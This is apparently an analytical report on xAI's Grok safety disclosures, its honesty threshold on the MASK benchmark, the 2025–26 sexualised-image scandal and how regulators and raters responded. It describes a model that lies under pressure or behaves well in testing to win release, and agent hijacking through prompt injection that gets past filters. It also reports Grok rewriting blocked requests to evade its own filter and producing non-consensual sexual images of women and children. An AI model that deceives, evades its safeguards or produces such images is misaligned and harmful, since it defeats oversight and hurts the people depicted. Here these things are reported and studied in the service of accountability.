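xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when a jailbreak accompanied them. This is difficult to reconcile with what the anonymous tester and AI Lab Watch saw. One reason may be that the card describes the product as it stood in August, with safeguards that it may have lacked in July. Another is that xAI built its test from requests with a clear intent to commit crimes, so the test may have missed requests that did not announce a criminal purpose. Outsiders could not check, because xAI kept the questions private.

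xAI's earlier model cards also contained a mistake. They presented their refusal results as covering six languages, but xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, that the results came only from the English prompts. When xAI tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the model answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests. xAI deserves some credit for admitting the error, which no reader of the first card could have found.

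The original card also described tests by UK AISI. According to AI Lab Watch, which kept the wording, xAI wrote that the institute's results largely agreed with its own. It reported that a version of Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other released models did, and that Grok 4 fell short of human professionals at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the institute's name and the whole paragraph without announcing the change or altering the date on the card. It kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4's hacking ability to be below a professional's.

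AI Lab Watch could not explain the deletion. UK AISI may have objected to being named or to how xAI described its results, or xAI may have decided against publicising the finding about weapons. If the deleted paragraph was accurate, xAI had probably given a government institute a version of Grok 4 without safeguards, which is a generous form of cooperation, even though it was secretive towards the public in July.

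### The one-in-two honesty threshold

xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be below one in two. xAI meant the second condition to guard against loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It reasoned that a tendency to deceive would make this more likely.

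MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model that it is marketing the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer to the tourist contradicts that belief, the answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of the 1,000 questions that the model answers with a lie.

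A model could therefore lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still meet xAI's condition. It need not be honest on the other 501, since refusals, evasive answers and questions on which the model has no stable belief also count as "not lying". AI Lab Watch reports that Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14%.

AI Lab Watch's main objection is that even a much stricter limit would do little to reduce the risk. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. The more worrying possibility is a model with goals of its own that behaves well during testing so that its developer will trust and release it. Such a model could get an excellent score on MASK, and so could one that openly pursued harmful goals. The score would also become less informative if xAI trained its models to do well on MASK.

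xAI and AI Lab Watch agreed on some points. xAI wrote in the framework that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised a test, and that realistic tests were hard to build. AI Lab Watch accepted that models in 2025 were not capable enough for misalignment to be very dangerous. The two disagreed about whether the framework would be useful once models became more capable, and AI Lab Watch has the stronger argument, because the framework contained no step that would catch a capable model pretending to be safe. xAI also didn't specify in the framework whether the threshold applied to models that only its staff used. In comments on LessWrong under *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, one reader doubted that MASK measured honesty properly, and the critic agreed that it might not.

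xAI may have chosen MASK partly because Hendrycks, its adviser, co-authored the benchmark. That doesn't make MASK a bad benchmark, but it was designed to measure lying under pressure, not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

AI Lab Watch was less critical of the condition on biology and chemistry, which it thought was on the right track, but it objected that an average can hide a serious weakness. If one jailbreak works every time, a malicious user can keep using it, however many other attacks fail. xAI had not said whether the limit of one in 20 applied to jailbroken requests. According to xAI's later figures for Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them directly and 20% when they added a prompt injection, text designed to get around the filter. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, so the share it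 answered may have been lower than 20%.

AI Lab Watch also did not believe xAI's claim that its precautions were sufficient to stop a determined criminal group, or any other attacker short of a government, from stealing its models. On the day xAI published the claim, the press revealed that it had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, and a week later Musk said that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code. Leaked conversations are weak evidence of how well a company guards its model weights, but the alleged theft by an insider is more relevant. AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI let an auditor comment publicly on its security.

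A few weeks after the framework appeared, AI Lab Watch wrote that xAI had not replied, and there is no sign of a public reply since. However, xAI has revised the framework twice. In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both thresholds and repeated a promise to add more. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both thresholds. It now says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable on all the evidence, and it no longer publishes a number that would rule out a release. xAI has therefore abandoned the threshold that AI Lab Watch ridiculed, but outsiders can no longer check a model against a published threshold.

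The 2026 version is more specific about security. xAI names the federal standard on which it bases its precautions and says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support them. In these evaluations, outside accountants examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This partly meets what AI Lab Watch had asked for, although large business customers often ask for the same thing.

### Model cards after Grok 4

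xAI kept publishing cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September, and there were cards for Grok 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6. It is unclear whether Grok 4.3, which appears in the later cards only as a point of comparison, had one of its own.

Some of the cards seem to have come late. AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a blog post from a training company, says that developers got Grok 4.20 on 10 March 2026, four weeks before the date on its card. xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and dated its card 14 July. But it released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and the card has the same date. The dates on the cards may be those of revisions, so the delays could be shorter than they look.

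The table shows three results relevant to the disputes above. The results on hijacking and malicious tasks concern agents. The malicious tasks included fraud, and xAI gave them to the model without trying to jailbreak it.

| Model | Date on card | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Malicious agent tasks it assisted with | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 2% | 14% | 43% |
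| Grok 4.1 (reasoning version) | 17 November 2025 | 5% | 14% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | 7 April 2026 | 33% | 30% | 27% on a modified test |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | No result | No result | 0.67% under new grading |

Grok 4.1 met xAI's honesty threshold by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points, so xAI could not be confident that the model's true rate of lying was below half. The company wrote in the card that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4, so xAI was presumably comparing it with the same model before that training.

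xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) disclosed more about the company's methods than before. xAI gave unnamed outside testers an early version of the model to probe its refusals and look for deception and scheming. It also ran an automated alignment audit, in which one AI system builds elaborate scenarios to try to make another misbehave. AI Lab Watch had recommended alignment audits over a benchmark threshold. But xAI did not mention the critique, and it based its audit on Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, so it is at least as likely to have been following a competitor's example as responding to AI Lab Watch.

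The results were mixed. In the audit's chat scenarios, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 14% of the time, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed this increase to the new model following instructions more closely. The agent results were much worse than before, as the table shows, and hijacking attacks now worked about one time in three. xAI may have changed how it ran those tests, but it did not say so. It wrote only that the model refused most malicious agent tasks and that safety training had greatly improved its robustness, so readers had to compare the cards to see the decline.

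The next two cards have no section on hijacking. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 also has no section on an alignment audit or outside safety testers. Its stated primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, and much of it compares Grok's coding and office work with rivals'. It does report on refusals, jailbreaks, self-harm, and biological and cyber capabilities, which is far more than xAI published when it launched Grok 4. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps because both agent tests in the table are public and anyone with API access can run them.

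Much of the large apparent improvement in the MASK result, to 0.67%, may come from a change in grading. xAI stopped counting an answer as a lie when the model was obviously playing a role. This is reasonable in that an actor who speaks false lines is not lying, but MASK often creates pressure by giving the model a role, as in the zoo example, and a tourist misled by a company's chatbot is no better off because the chatbot was playing a role. xAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so nobody can separate the effect of the new rule from a real change in the model. It described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

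SpaceXAI corrected its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 within five days. The 17 August revision changed the results for MASK, self-harm and one of the hacking tests, among others. This time xAI listed the corrections at the front of the card, whereas a year earlier it had removed UK AISI's findings without telling anyone. The card also dropped the section on political bias, a subject that had caused xAI some of its worst publicity.

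### Other reasons for xAI to publish

In August 2025, within six weeks of the launch, xAI published a system card with test results and the overdue framework, both of which the critics had asked for. It did not credit them in either document, and it had other reasons to act.

The EU's AI Act is the strongest rival explanation. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, 18 days before the card appeared, and xAI had just said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. In the card, xAI specified that the results applied to the versions of Grok 4 available to customers "including in the EU". But the code mainly requires developers to send their safety documents to the European Commission, and to publish summaries only where necessary. It is therefore a better explanation for why xAI would write a framework and test its model than for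 why it published the results. The criticism probably affected the timing and the decision to publish, while the EU rules and the Seoul commitments made some document likely anyway.

xAI's later changes follow the law more clearly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025, too late to have required the August documents. xAI published its December framework two days before the act took effect and stated in it that it complied with the act. The company also changed its definition of a catastrophe. In August it had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it kept the financial threshold but adopted the act's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The act requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so xAI can no longer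 lawfully release one without a report, as it did with Grok 4.

By June 2026 the EU's influence was just as visible. xAI organised its framework around the four categories of risk in the EU code. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, names a representative in Estonia and gives the date the model entered the EU market. xAI probably kept publishing disclosures more because of legal duties than because of the criticism of July 2025.

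There is little evidence that federal customers demanded more openness. The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, when Grok 4 had been out for five days and still had no model card. Government demand may have mattered more later, since AWS began offering Grok 4.6 in its cloud region for US government work in August 2026 (AWS, 2026). However, xAI was already publishing model cards by then.

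The clearest new sign of cooperation came on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed for such tests, but NIST does not say whether xAI has agreed to this.

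Criticism of Grok 4's launch is unlikely to have been the main reason xAI signed the agreement. Ten months had passed, and two companies uninvolved in the dispute signed at the same time, which suggests a wider push by the Commerce Department. xAI also had earlier contacts with government testers. In its August 2025 framework, it credited NIST, CAISI's parent agency, with helping to identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should not assist with. In the months before the agreement, xAI faced much heavier pressure over sexualised images made with Grok than it had over the launch, and its parent company was preparing to sell shares to the public that June.

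In its announcement, NIST did not promise to publish the results. CAISI did publish its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, which it carried out with no known involvement from DeepSeek. The public may therefore learn less about Grok than it did about DeepSeek's models, even though xAI agreed to the tests.

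## Investigations of sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, Grok began posting sexualised images on X in large numbers. Regulators, prosecutors and courts in at least seven countries became involved, whereas Grok 4's missing system card had troubled mainly AI specialists. Outsiders could measure the problem without help from X or xAI because Grok posted the images publicly.

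### What Grok allowed on X

Users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, can call on Grok by mentioning its account in a post. On 29 December 2025, X gave them a feature for altering real photographs, including by removing people's clothes or changing their poses, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result underneath without anyone asking her permission. Most of the people in the resulting images were women, and some appeared to be children.

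xAI also offers Grok through its own website and app, where users can make images in private. This standalone version had a "spicy" mode for sexual content. Researchers could count only the public images on X, and some regulators had power over X but not over standalone Grok.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites a CNN report that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. That suggests the weak safeguards were not simply an oversight, though Musk's frustration does not show that he ordered the restrictions removed.

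### AI Forensics' sample

The first systematic count came from AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected posts from 25 December to 1 January, including 50,000 that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok posted. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, users asked for an image. The figures that newspapers repeated come from the 20,000 images. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

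Gemini classed 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it rules out large errors by Gemini but not moderate ones. Bouchaud did not filter the images by subject, but made no claim that the results would hold beyond the images collected.

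Minimal attire in an image does not establish a lack of consent, because some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, so it is only indirect evidence about the images.

The other widely quoted figure is that 2% of images, about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds and people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud looked through these images and found 30 (0.15% of the sample) that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. Some of the children looked younger than five. Even 30 such images show that Grok's safeguards had failed. Most of the users in Bouchaud's examples had asked for what they wanted without any trick, and Grok had complied.

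### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, published a larger estimate on 22 January in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* describes the method. Grok's account published 4,621,335 posts with images between 29 December and 8 January, and the Center picked 20,000 of them at random. With the help of AI, it identified 101 photorealistic sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled post represents about 231 posts, which gives an estimate of roughly 23,300 such images. The total for adults and children comes from the same calculation, applied to the 12,995 sexualised images that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded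 X with millions of sexualized images* reports for the sample.

The Center's estimate of 23,338 is more precise than a count of 101 images can support. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classification could matter more, because so few of the images showed children. Wrongly counting one post in 400 as a sexualised image of a child would have added 50 false cases to the sample and about 11,500 to the estimate. The Center tried to avoid such mistakes by counting only people who were "clearly under the age of 18", which should bias the estimate downwards.

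The Center did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the people shown had consented, whether a photograph was already sexualised, or whether Grok had edited an image or generated a new one. It also did not determine which images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless states that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which goes beyond what the Center established.

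A separate count using different methods closely matches the Center's estimate for women, which suggests that this part of the estimate is solid. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether the images were sexual. Its conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, compared with the Center's figure of just under 2 million in 11 days.

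The evidence about children is less consistent. AI Forensics and the Center each examined 20,000 images, but AI Forensics found 30 sexualised images of apparent children and the Center found 101. AI Forensics' sample includes four days before the editing feature arrived, and the two groups used different definitions. At AI Forensics' lower rate, all 4.6 million posts would include about 7,000 such images. Grok probably posted thousands of them, and perhaps more than 20,000. These counts exclude images that people made privately on standalone Grok.

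### X's lawsuit against the Center

The Center published its estimate despite having already spent years in court with X. In July 2023 X sued the Center over its research on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the Center had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and that the resulting reports had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. X appealed after a federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech.

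The lawsuit shows the risk of studying a company that does not want the attention, though X filed it well before the Grok study and was not retaliating for the findings about images. Defending a claim takes money and staff time even if the claim fails, so a smaller organisation might reasonably choose another subject. Researchers who test a company's model without permission face similar contract terms.

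X can also make research harder without suing anyone. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the research group AlgorithmWatch on non-consensual sexual images, a problem on the platform that extends well beyond Grok. The published studies of Grok come from groups that were willing and able to continue, and nobody knows how many others gave up or never started.

### What product tests could not reveal

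The image counts could show that Grok's safeguards had failed, but not how much effort xAI had put into them. On 2 February 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation based partly on internal documents. According to Vergnolle's account of it, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Vergnolle contrasts the size of the team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. That comparison is of limited use, because a good filter works as well for 80 million users as for one. Comparing the team with its workload may be more informative. During 2025 xAI released several versions of Grok and added tools for making images and videos, each of which needed its own tests and safeguards. Two or three people could hardly have done all of that well. However, staff elsewhere in the company may have helped, and managers could have overruled a larger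 team, so the team's size may help explain the failures but does not prove what caused them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X had published and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

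### Official responses in January and February 2026

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, the day AI Forensics published its report. It gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK, and X replied in time. Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January.

Some governments acted before completing an investigation. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. A company loses users immediately when its product is blocked, but the public learns nothing new about the company. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

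The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January to determine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X's annual reports did not discuss those risks.

On 3 February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of an older criminal investigation, which they had widened in January to include the images. X called the search politically motivated. Unlike other assessors, investigators conducting a search can take documents without relying on the company to choose which ones to hand over.

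The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, announced investigations of X and xAI on the same day. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the Commissioner could ask whether the companies had any lawful basis for altering it. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened an inquiry into X.

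### Why Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok

The Information Commissioner had powers over xAI, but Ofcom's powers did not cover images people made with xAI's standalone Grok chatbot. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services on which users see material from other users. X is such a service, and other users see the images Grok posts there, but someone using the standalone app communicates only with the chatbot. In its October 2026 update, Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images on standalone Grok because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots.

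The same request to the same model could therefore fall inside or outside Ofcom's investigation depending on where the user typed it. If the user later shared the image on X, X would have duties concerning the post, but the image would already exist.

Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that, under European law, X should have included them all in its risk reports because each is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The European Commission has not said publicly whether it agrees. If it does, platforms could not avoid scrutiny of a risky product by leaving it out of their own assessments.

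### Changes at X and xAI

The companies made several changes in 2026. The table sets each beside the events that came before it.

| Date | Change | What came before | Does the change match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image editing to paying users | AI Forensics' report and Ofcom's request, both on 5 January | Poorly, because subscribers could continue |
| 14 January | X announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing where that was illegal | The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, and Ofcom's formal investigation | Closely, but only on X |
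| January | xAI introduced similar restrictions on standalone Grok | Contact with Ofcom | Closely in principle, but testers still obtained such images |
| By October | X closed gaps in its age checks for pornography | Ofcom found the gaps while investigating X | Exactly |
| By October | xAI stopped people in the UK from viewing or making pornography with standalone Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with them | Further contact with Ofcom | Closely, but only in the UK |

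The limit to paying users came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, so Ofcom plausibly influenced it. It was a strange remedy because it made users easier to identify but did not make the images acceptable. Virginia later alleged that the limit let Musk's companies profit from the images, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

By 14 January, so many governments were pressing X that their effects cannot be separated. The British government had threatened to ban X, and 28 campaign groups had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. The Center and the New York Times published their counts on 22 January, too late to have caused either change on X. AI Forensics' report came early enough to have done so, but X did not credit it.

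Ofcom's influence is clearest in the later changes. It used its legal powers to gather evidence and found that accounts without age verification could still reach some pornography on X. It told the company, and then reported that X had fixed the problem. Neither side has published the evidence, so outsiders have only Ofcom's account.

xAI's changes to standalone Grok are more surprising, because Ofcom had said openly that it could not investigate illegal images there. xAI may have wanted to avoid making matters worse for X, or expected Parliament to extend the law to chatbots. It also limited the later restrictions to people with British internet addresses, which suggests that it was responding to British pressure and had not changed its mind about the product.

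### Retests after the January restrictions

Several groups checked whether the restrictions worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, reports that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is the best evidence of improvement, because the same group measured the same thing before and after the restrictions.

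X announced its second set of restrictions only on 14 January, so it had probably begun tightening Grok's filters earlier. Limiting access to paying users would have reduced the number of images, but there is no obvious reason for it to have so sharply reduced the share showing people in minimal attire, unless subscribers were requesting very different pictures.

AI Forensics found that the standalone Grok website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. The New York Times found in late January that Grok on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It also reported that people could still make sexual images in private on the app and website.

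These findings are hard to reconcile with Ofcom's statement that in January xAI restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service. The restrictions may have come after the tests or been easy to get round. Ofcom described the restrictions but did not publish a test of how well they worked.

*Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* (Tom's Guide) reports that Reuters tested Grok in February and found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. A safeguard that fails when the user states the lack of consent is unlikely to work when the user says nothing about it.

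Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok's website. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. xAI had still not removed the material five months after promising restrictions. People could have made the images before January, so the finding does not show that Grok was still producing them. However, Clubic also reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly, which makes newer images likely.

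On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images in the Center's sample that appeared to show children were still publicly available in posts on X. Some of the others remained accessible at a separate web address after X had removed the post.

Two reports disagree about what a September investigation by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the New York Times found. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian group found Grok still generating banned material. *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian account of the same investigation published by PCWPlus, reports that X had tightened its controls on Grok and that the remaining problem was what users posted. The investigation is therefore better evidence that abuse material persisted on X than that Grok was still making it.

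The most recent test comes from Virginia's attorney general, who published the results in a lawsuit that November. Investigators using a test account found that Grok sometimes blocked a request and then carried out nearly the same request when it was worded differently. When they asked why it had blocked a request, Grok identified the words responsible, rewrote the request to avoid the filter, and then carried out the new version. These are one party's allegations, but anyone with an account can try to repeat the test.

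### The state of the cases in December 2026

Almost a year after the images appeared, none of the main regulators had announced a final decision.

| Authority | Target | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X | Assessing the evidence; no provisional decision announced |
| European Commission | X | Open; no findings issued |
| UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | No sign of a decision |
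| Irish Data Protection Commission | X | No sign of a decision |
| French prosecutors | X | Criminal investigation; no sign of a trial |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | Both restored access early in 2026, after assurances from X |
| Virginia and Oregon | X, xAI and SpaceX | Lawsuits filed on 23 November; no ruling |

In October Ofcom said it would decide whether X had complied with its duties. If it suspects a breach, it must first send X a provisional view and let the company respond, so a final decision could still take some time. Ofcom has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators handled those reports.

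On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. She warned that if the Commission cannot enforce the Digital Services Act over sexual images of children, which few dispute are illegal, it will struggle with contested subjects such as disinformation. She also described intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Act. This pressure may help explain the delay, although complex investigations of large platforms often take more than a year.

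French prosecutors appear to be pursuing a more serious theory, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. Vergnolle links to a *Le Monde* report from March that they suspected this. The case would then be about intent rather than poor safeguards, and the prosecutors would need evidence from inside the company to prove intent.

Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of failing to build adequate safeguards and misleading consumers about them. Virginia argues that the January announcement was deceptive because people could still make non-consensual images on standalone Grok. The retests therefore matter legally as well as technically, because they let outsiders check a specific claim about an announced safeguard. According to Tom's Guide, these are the first lawsuits by American states over the images.

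The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* reports that sixteen other plaintiffs, including the city of Baltimore, had already sued xAI. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued the company, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). In Britain, the legislator Jess Asato has brought a case over sexualised images of herself. xAI denies liability, arguing that obviously fictitious material cannot breach a person's right to privacy.

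X's safety team replied to the two states that people had deliberately violated its terms of service to make the images, and that it had blocked such requests and worked with the police. The US Justice Department had also argued in August that users alone were to blame. Users did choose to make the requests, but this defence is weak for the first weeks, when Grok carried out plain requests in public and nobody had to get around a safeguard.

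Clubic reports that SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A risk of that size gives the company a stronger financial reason to improve its safeguards than any published study could.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

In May 2026, while the Commission's case was still open, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban covers "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. It took effect on 2 December as part of the AI Act.

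The ban covers systems built to make such images, people who use systems to make them, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The rule on safeguards matters most for Grok, because Grok is a general chatbot and xAI can argue that it did not build it to undress people. A regulator would then have to decide whether Grok's filters were good enough. Retests like those by Reuters and AI Forensics would be obvious evidence, which outsiders could submit because the ban lets anyone complain to the authorities or go to court.

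National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives her view some support. It reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the ban's first day and that outsiders could not verify their safeguards. But the new rule has one advantage over the Digital Services Act, which is that it applies directly to the maker of an AI system. The authorities can therefore act against standalone Grok without first showing that it is part of X.

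The Commission began with the companies that help people find such tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the tools from spreading. Its announcement did not mention Grok, X or xAI.

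## Safety ratings of firms that leave questions unanswered

Regulators investigating Grok could require X to answer their questions. Organisations that publish safety ratings have no such power, so they rely on public documents and on questionnaires that companies can ignore. Ratings let readers compare many developers at once, but raters must decide how to treat unanswered questions.

Suppose a rater asks a company ten questions about good practice. The company gives five good answers and two bad ones, and leaves three blank. If the rater counts blanks as failures, the company scores 50%. If the rater ignores them, it scores five out of seven, or 71%. Ignoring blanks rewards companies for hiding bad answers, but counting them as failures penalizes companies that follow good practice without disclosing it. The rater could instead publish a range, here 50% to 80%, but ranges are hard to turn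 into a ranking.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since November 2024. For the fourth (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also emailed the companies a questionnaire. Almost half of it concerned whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

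Seven outside experts, six of them academics, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66 out of 4.3, which is a C+.

The institute sets no fixed penalty for missing information. Where its staff found nothing, the entry in the evidence sheets is "not mentioned" or "no information found", and each reviewer decides how much that matters. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

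One of the ten indicators in information sharing penalises silence directly, as it records whether the company returned the institute's questionnaire. Another records whether the company endorsed the institute's own statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The second is hard to justify as a measure of openness, since a company could disclose everything about its safety work and still oppose the ban.

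Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the questionnaire in 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Returning it did not guarantee a better grade. Z.ai scored 0.88, only slightly above Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, and got an F on governance, where Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Z.ai had skipped the whistleblowing questions by reporting no changes since the previous year.

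A company that answers questions can also reveal weaknesses that a silent company keeps hidden. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to internal use of its models, and it indicated that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. It made no such recommendation to xAI or DeepSeek, which had disclosed nothing on the subject.

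### What silence cost xAI

xAI makes a good test case because it had answered the questionnaire in earlier editions and stopped in 2026. Its overall score fell from 1.17, a D, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition, to 0.65, an F. The index does not give points for individual indicators, so nobody outside the panel can divide the loss exactly between silence and conduct. The domain grades and the reviewers' comments allow an estimate.

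| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Reviewers' main complaints in 2026 | Silence or known conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | No results on whether Grok can automate AI research, and weak efforts to draw out its full abilities | Mostly missing disclosure |
| Current harms | F | F | Sexualised images, including of minors | Known conduct |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | Nobody clearly in charge of decisions, and no oversight body | Weaknesses in a published document |
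| Existential safety | F | F | Little evidence that the company engages with the subject | Mostly missing disclosure |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | No published whistleblowing policy | Mostly silence |
| Information sharing | C | D | No questionnaire, and few public positions on regulation | Mostly silence |

The image scandal was xAI's worst known conduct, but it could not lower the company's letter grade for current harms, which was already an F in early December 2025, weeks before the images appeared. The scandal may have lowered the average behind that grade, but the institute does not publish averages for single domains.

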